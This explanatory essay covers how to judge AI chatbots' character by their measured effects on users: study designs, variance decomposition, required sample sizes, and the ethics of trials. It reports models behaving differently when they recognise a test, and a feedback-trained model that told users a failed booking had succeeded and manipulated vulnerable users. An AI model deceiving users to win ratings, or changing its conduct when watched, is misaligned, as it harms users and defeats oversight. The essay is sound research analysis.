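The conversations with Claude came from the product that people use, whereas ImpactBench tested models through an API, which lets software send text to a model directly. The researchers gave the models no system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation) unless a scenario required one. Products may also have memory of earlier conversations, filters for dangerous content, and special modes for students or children. ImpactBench's teenage scenarios therefore don't show how a chatbot behaves in an account set up for a teenager.

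These additions could make a product safer or riskier than the model alone. A filter might catch a message about suicide that the model would have handled badly, while a memory feature might deepen a lonely person's attachment. A parent choosing an app therefore needs test results for the app itself.

Tests run through an API can be distorted because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. ImpactBench checked that the simulated users' secret instructions hadn't leaked into the conversations, but couldn't determine whether a model had realized that it was talking to another model. If it had, it might have behaved better than usual, or it might have acted out the misbehavior it thought the testers were looking for.

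## What a change in users can show about a model's character

A trial can show that a chatbot changed the people who used it. How much that reveals about the chatbot depends on who the people were, how long they used it and what the researchers compared it with. The main studies of models' character differ on all of these points.

| Study | What varied | Comparator | Length of use | Outcome | Did self-report, behavior and effect agree? |
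|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | One another, and people | One item per conversation | Questionnaire scores | Self-report only |
| Contreras | 25 models | One another | One reply | Ratings of replies | Self-report and behavior mostly disagreed |
| Zou and colleagues | One Big Five trait | High or low setting | 8 or 9 turns | Users' impressions | Self-report and impressions agreed weakly |
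| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness | Colder versions | Four weeks | Attachment, beliefs, health | Friendly behavior affected attachment but not health |
| Cheng and colleagues | Taking the user's side | Critical version | 8 rounds | Views of a quarrel | Behavior and effect agreed |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattery | Neutral version | Three weeks | Social life, advice seeking | Behavior and effect partly agreed |
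| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra flattery | No chat, ordinary chatbot | 3 minutes | Economic choices | Behavior and effect disagreed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Models, training, instructions | No persuasion | 9 minutes | Political views | More factual claims went with larger effects |
| MIT Media Lab | Ten models | One another | Up to 6 turns | Judged conduct | Behavior only |

None of these studies measured self-report, behavior and effects on people in the same models, so they can't show directly which of the three is the best guide to a model's character.

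### One trait or a whole model

Five of the studies (Zou, Kirk, Cheng, Ibrahim, and Conlon and Schwardmann) changed one trait of a chatbot and tried to keep everything else the same. Such experiments show how a trait affects people, but not how much of that trait an unadjusted model has, so a trial with a steered Llama provides little evidence about the character of Llama itself. Changing one trait may also change others. Kirk and colleagues' friendlier versions, for example, were also more sycophantic.

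Meyer, Contreras and the MIT Media Lab compared whole models instead. That is closer to what someone choosing a chatbot wants to know, but whole models differ in many ways, so researchers can't tell which trait caused the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models and also changed the instructions and training of some of them.

Researchers can combine the two approaches to predict each model's effect on people. A trial estimates how much a trait affects people, and a test of many models shows how much of the trait each one has. Kirk and colleagues had the data to do this because they scored 100 models on the same friendliness scale as the versions they had steered. The prediction would still assume that friendliness affects people the same way in a different model. It would also have to follow the curve they found, since people did not like the friendliest version most.

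### Separating the model from the user

Suppose that two people, Dana and Eli, each talk to two models, and researchers measure how much their mood improves. The figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Eli | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Average | +5 | +3 | +4 |

The overall average is 4. Model A is one point above it and Dana is two points above it, so you would expect Dana to gain 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 points from model A. She gained 9. The other two points could come from a good fit between Dana and this model, or from noise, such as good news that morning. In general:

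outcome = overall average + model + user + fit + noise

If these parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up in the same way:

σ²(outcome) = σ²(model) + σ²(user) + σ²(fit) + σ²(noise)

Only the model's part of a change in a user reflects a tendency to affect people in general, because the fit between a model and a user is specific to that pair. For example, Eli did better with model B, even though model A is better for users on average.

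Psychologists have used this approach, called the Social Relations Model, for decades to study how people affect one another. David Kenny, who helped develop it, and Back explain it in *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) using the example of friends in a club. Alan may think Debby is intelligent because he thinks that of most people, because most people think it of her, or because he in particular is impressed by her. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, adds the group as another source of variation, since some teams are more trusting than others whoever is in them. For chatbots, the equivalent might be the app or the subject of conversation.

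To separate these parts, researchers need each person to deal with several others, as in speed dating, where every woman meets several men and every man meets several women. *Why Do You Make Us Feel Good?* (Berrios, Totterdell and Niven, 2013) used a speed-dating event, in which 40 volunteers each had six or seven dates, to study people who consistently make others feel a certain way. The same design would suit chatbots, with each user talking to several models and each model to many users. Every pair would have to talk at least twice, because a single conversation can't show whether Dana's extra two points would happen again.

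Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment came close to this, since each person talked to several versions of the chatbot. But it used only two underlying models, too few to estimate how much models vary.

The design works best for effects that fade quickly, such as a change of mood. Whatever people learn or come to believe with one model will carry over to the next, so a long trial usually gives each person a single model. Random assignment still makes the comparison of averages fair, but the trial can't separate how well a model suits a particular person from other variation between people. If Eli had spent the month with model A, nobody could tell that he would have been better off with model B.

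### How large a model's share might be

Back and Kenny give typical results for people, as shares of the total variation.

| What researchers measured | Person judging or acting | Person on the receiving end | Particular pair | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of personality | 20% | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| Liking | 17% | 13% | 38% | 32% |
| Behavior | 31% | 2% | 67% (with noise) | |

In a study of chatbots, the user would judge or act, and the model would be the one judged or acted toward. The 2% means that people hardly differ in the behavior they consistently bring out in others. They differ more in the feelings they bring out, as Eisenkraft and Elfenbein found in work groups. If models resemble people in this, their effects on users' feelings will be easier to find than their effects on users' behavior. But models could easily vary more than people do, or less.

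Therapists may be a better comparison, since their patients come to them for help. According to *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes*, the choice of therapist plausibly explains 3% to 10% of the variation in how patients do. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, the variance was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between patients of the same therapist, so the therapists' share was:

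2.117 / (2.117 + 34.641) = 5.8%

Even so, 43 of the 61 therapists in that study were statistically indistinguishable from the average. Eight were clearly better and ten clearly worse. A similar study of chatbots might show that the choice of model matters, but not how most models rank.

*PRISM-X* (2026) compared how people behaved in conversations with four chatbots and found hardly any differences. Scores for how much people disclosed about themselves ranged only from 2.48 to 2.63 between chatbots, but from 1.80 to 2.88 between types of conversation. The paper concludes that users' behavior depends largely on the person. But the subject of the conversation clearly mattered too, and how people behave during a chat may not reflect how it affects them afterwards.

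The same method can show how far a model's self-reports depend on the questionnaire. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested the stated preferences of five models about 15 outcomes, using several different instruments. On whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, the variance was 0.154 between models, 0.047 from models responding differently to different instruments, and 0.223 from noise. Averaging over five instruments and five repetitions of each gives a reliability of:

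0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) ≈ .89

This was the only preference that a different instrument would have reproduced. For four of the 15 outcomes, the researchers found no stable differences between the models, and averaging more answers wouldn't help if no such differences exist.

### How many users a study needs

The same formula shows how many users it takes to measure a model's average effect. As an illustrative example, suppose that models account for 1% of the variation in some outcome, such as wellbeing after a month, and that each user is randomly given one model. The reliability of a model's average with n users is:

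reliability = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/n)

This gives a reliability of about .50 with 100 users per model, .80 with 400 and .90 with 900. At .50, repeating the study with new users would produce a noticeably different ranking. If the models' share were 5.8%, as it was for the therapists, 100 users per model would give a reliability of .86. Reliability here means only that the result would repeat with similar users and topics, so a model could still rank first for advice about work and last for advice about grief.

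A 1% share of the variance is small, but it could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Because √0.01 = 0.1, the standard deviation between models is a tenth of the standard deviation across all users. A model one standard deviation better than the average model would therefore raise its users' scores by 0.1 of the standard deviation across all users.

The second illustrative example concerns a trial of two versions of a chatbot. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is then:

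n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Detecting an effect of d = 0.20 takes about 392 people per group, and d = 0.10 takes about 1,570. Kirk and colleagues had 394 to 402 people at each level of friendliness, about enough to detect an effect of 0.20 between two levels. By combining the two friendly versions into one group and the two cold versions into another, they could detect an effect of about 0.14.

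Measuring people before the trial as well as after makes the trial more sensitive. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, the trial needs about half as many people, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

Differences between users are much harder to detect. If a chatbot's effects on lonely people and on others differ by 0.20, researchers would need about 3,140 people in total to detect the difference, four times as many as for a single effect of that size. Kirk and colleagues found no significant differences of this kind, but the difficulty of detecting them is one reason not to conclude that everyone responds to friendliness in the same way.

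### When the same conduct helps one user and harms another

A blunt reply about a business plan may keep one person from losing their savings and discourage another whose plan would have worked. The average effect could be zero even though the reply mattered a great deal to both. Such an average arguably describes the mix of users more than the model.

It is best to say which users an effect applies to and, where there are enough users, to report it separately for different groups. How well a model adapts to each person is also part of its character. A considerate teacher speaks differently to a nervous student than to an overconfident one, and we don't usually think this makes the teacher's character less real.

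Models behave differently with different people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated users with various mental health problems and six aims. Chatbots behaved in more concerning ways with these users than with a psychologically healthy adult who had the same aims. The aim mattered too. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly drew less concerning replies than the others, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky. A trial that leaves out vulnerable people would therefore miss both how they react and how the model treats them.

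### When good advice upsets people

If a colleague tells you the night before a presentation that it is confusing, you will probably feel worse but give a better talk. Someone who looked only at your mood that evening would conclude that the colleague had harmed you. This is a good reason not to rely on mood alone, but it is a weak argument against judging by effects, since researchers could also measure how good the talk was.

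Judging a model by its effects on users is harder when there is no agreed result to measure. Someone who asks whether to leave their marriage may be miserable a year later whatever they decided, and nobody can observe how the other choice would have turned out. Sound advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. A large trial averages out the luck, but it can't explain what happened in one conversation. A better test of whether a model was honest with a particular person is whether it had good reason, at the time, for what it said.

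### When an average hides severe harm

If a chatbot leaves one user in 1,000 worse off by three standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 0.003 standard deviations. By the formula above, a trial would need about 1.7 million people per group to detect it.

Counting severe cases takes fewer people than averaging scores, but it still takes a lot. To distinguish a model that seriously harms two users in 1,000 from one that harms one in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group. The month-long trial of friendliness had about 2,000 people altogether, so its finding of no clear effect on health is good evidence about typical users but almost none about rare, serious harm.

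Researchers can look for rare harm more directly by recruiting people at higher risk, with suitable protection, or by searching records of real conversations. They can also test whether a model encourages a simulated user to do something dangerous. If it repeatedly does, the developer has good reason to change the model, even without knowing how many people would follow its advice.

### When the harm falls on someone else

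If a chatbot convinces you that you don't owe your sister an apology, she may suffer most of the harm. Researchers could ask her too, so some effects on third parties are measurable. But a measure limited to users can make a bad model look good. A shop owner who wants fake reviews may be delighted with a model that writes convincing ones, but the reviews harm customers who never talked to it.

Models also increasingly carry out tasks without talking to anyone. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a security test in which a model targeted a real software project run by outsiders. A survey of users would be useless for judging such conduct, and the main evidence is the record of what the model did.

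### Training a model on its effects

Once developers can measure a model's effects, they may want to train it to produce better ones. The danger is known as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains this by splitting the reward used in training into the quality that developers want and an irrelevant feature that people happen to reward. In a simple version:

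reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

Suppose α is 0.6, so the reward gives a weight of 0.6 to quality and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature, flattery. An honest reply that scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for flattery gets a reward of 0.56. A worse reply that scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for flattery gets 0.72, so training favors it. The reward might have been good enough for comparing ordinary replies if they were all about equally flattering. It fails here because training pushes the model toward whatever replies score highest.

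In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave a good rating.

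In one experiment with simulated therapy conversations, only some of the users were easy to manipulate. Even when these vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test with 20 randomly chosen users would include no vulnerable ones about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't flag the manipulative models either. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' scores on such tests more than it improved their behavior.

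The experiment probably made the vulnerable users unusually easy to spot, since their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent. The users were also simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products. It does show that a model can learn to treat a small group badly without anyone intending it to, and that its average rating would keep improving as it did so.

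A thumbs-up is a poor measure of a benefit that takes months to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on people's immediate preferences and gives too little weight to later consequences. For example, a student may prefer a chatbot that writes the essay for them and learn nothing as a result. In a milder example from the friendliness trial, people's first impressions overstated how much they would enjoy a friendly chatbot after a month.

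Waiting longer before measuring isn't enough. Denton and colleagues point out that social media and video platforms made a similar change. The platforms first chose what to show people by counting clicks and likes, then moved to "long-term value". They mostly measured this by whether people kept using the platform, so someone who wanted to quit and couldn't would count as a success.

Developers also fall back on quick ratings for a technical reason. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's wellbeing, describes the difficulty as a credit-assignment problem. If someone has five conversations a week with a model for 12 weeks, with ten replies in each, and then fills in one wellbeing questionnaire, the developer has a single score with which to decide which of 600 replies to encourage. Most of the change in that score probably came from the person's job, health and relationships.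 Training works much better with frequent feedback, so it tends to follow whatever frequent feedback is available, such as ratings or conversation length.

A more workable approach is to use trials to find out which conduct helps people, train the model on that conduct, and keep the measured effects as a separate check. If a trial found that students learn more when a model asks for their ideas first, a developer could train it to do that. The developer would then need a new trial, because the trained model might ask for ideas in a routine way that no longer helps.

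Public scores could create the same problem. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy organization, wants independent evaluators to publish scores for how well models support critical thinking or handle a mental health crisis, so that companies compete to improve their scores. This has worked for tests of ability, and it could draw attention to effects that companies now study only in private, if at all. But the organization warns that sycophancy and humanlike behavior are only proxies for harm. A company could raise its score by reducing both, yet leave its users no better off. Evaluators could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and regularly comparing the scores with results from people.

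### Who decides which changes are good

Some effects are easy to judge. Few people would object to a chatbot that helps someone calculate their taxes correctly or makes them less likely to kill themselves. But people can disagree about whether many other effects are good, even when those effects are measured very well.

In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot, and about 17% of them used it. Patients with access had more diagnostic tests and fewer prescriptions. Months later, testing was still up 1.6 percentage points, but the drop in prescriptions had faded. Doctors found these patients easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, but less likely to follow instructions.

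Whether this was an improvement depends on facts the study couldn't establish. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been appropriate, and some of the extra tests may have cost money without a matching benefit. It also depends on values, since a doctor may see a patient who doesn't follow instructions as a problem, while the patient may feel better informed and more in control.

Denton and colleagues argue that developers should state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period, by which values, and who gains or loses. They also warn about paternalism, since ideas of a good life differ between cultures and what people want now may conflict with what a developer thinks is good for them. For example, someone who is tired and wants a finished letter may not want a writing lesson.

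One way to limit paternalism is to let users set the standard. Researchers could ask people at the start what they hope to get from a chatbot, and later whether they got it. This seems better than using the developer's goals, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because using a chatbot can change what people want. Kirk and colleagues found that the friendly versions made people more interested in AI companionship. If those people later say they are glad to have an AI companion, their approval is partly a result of the treatment researchers are trying to judge.

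Researchers can at least separate the size of an effect from their opinion of it. ImpactBench partly does this by not combining its scores to name a single best model. A parent and an employer can therefore weigh the scores differently, although the choice of what to measure is still a value judgment.

### The ethics of testing on people

The most convincing way to show that a model causes harm is an experiment that gives it to some people and not to others. This is acceptable when the effects are mild and temporary and people agree to take part. It would be indefensible to assign suicidal people to a chatbot that researchers expect to make them worse. The evidence on the most serious harms will therefore probably stay weaker than the evidence on mood or opinions.

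The friendliness trial took reasonable precautions. Ethics bodies at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford approved it. Participants gave informed consent and could press a "Report Harm" button at any time to end a conversation and alert the researchers, though they used it only for technical problems. They also received educational material every week and an explanation of the study's aims at the end. About 93% said they had enjoyed taking part, but the trial itself gives reason not to treat enjoyment as proof of benefit.

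Researchers can't get full consent in every experiment, because people may respond differently if they know that a chatbot will flatter them or argue against their views. Sometimes researchers have to wait until afterwards to explain the purpose, which is easier to justify when the effect is small and reversible. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, for example, researchers could correct false beliefs straight after the conversation. They can't be sure of undoing a month of emotional dependence.

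Large trials also raise an ethical problem. In the earlier example, with 23,500 people per group, about 47 people in one group and 24 in the other would be seriously harmed. To prove the difference, researchers would have to allow roughly 23 more people to be seriously harmed.

It is usually better to test an improvement. Researchers could let one group keep using an ordinary chatbot and give the other a version with less flattery or better responses to a crisis. Nobody faces more risk than before unless the change backfires, and researchers can end the trial early if one version is clearly safer. When a model has already encouraged someone to harm themselves, the conversation alone is enough reason for the developer to fix the model.
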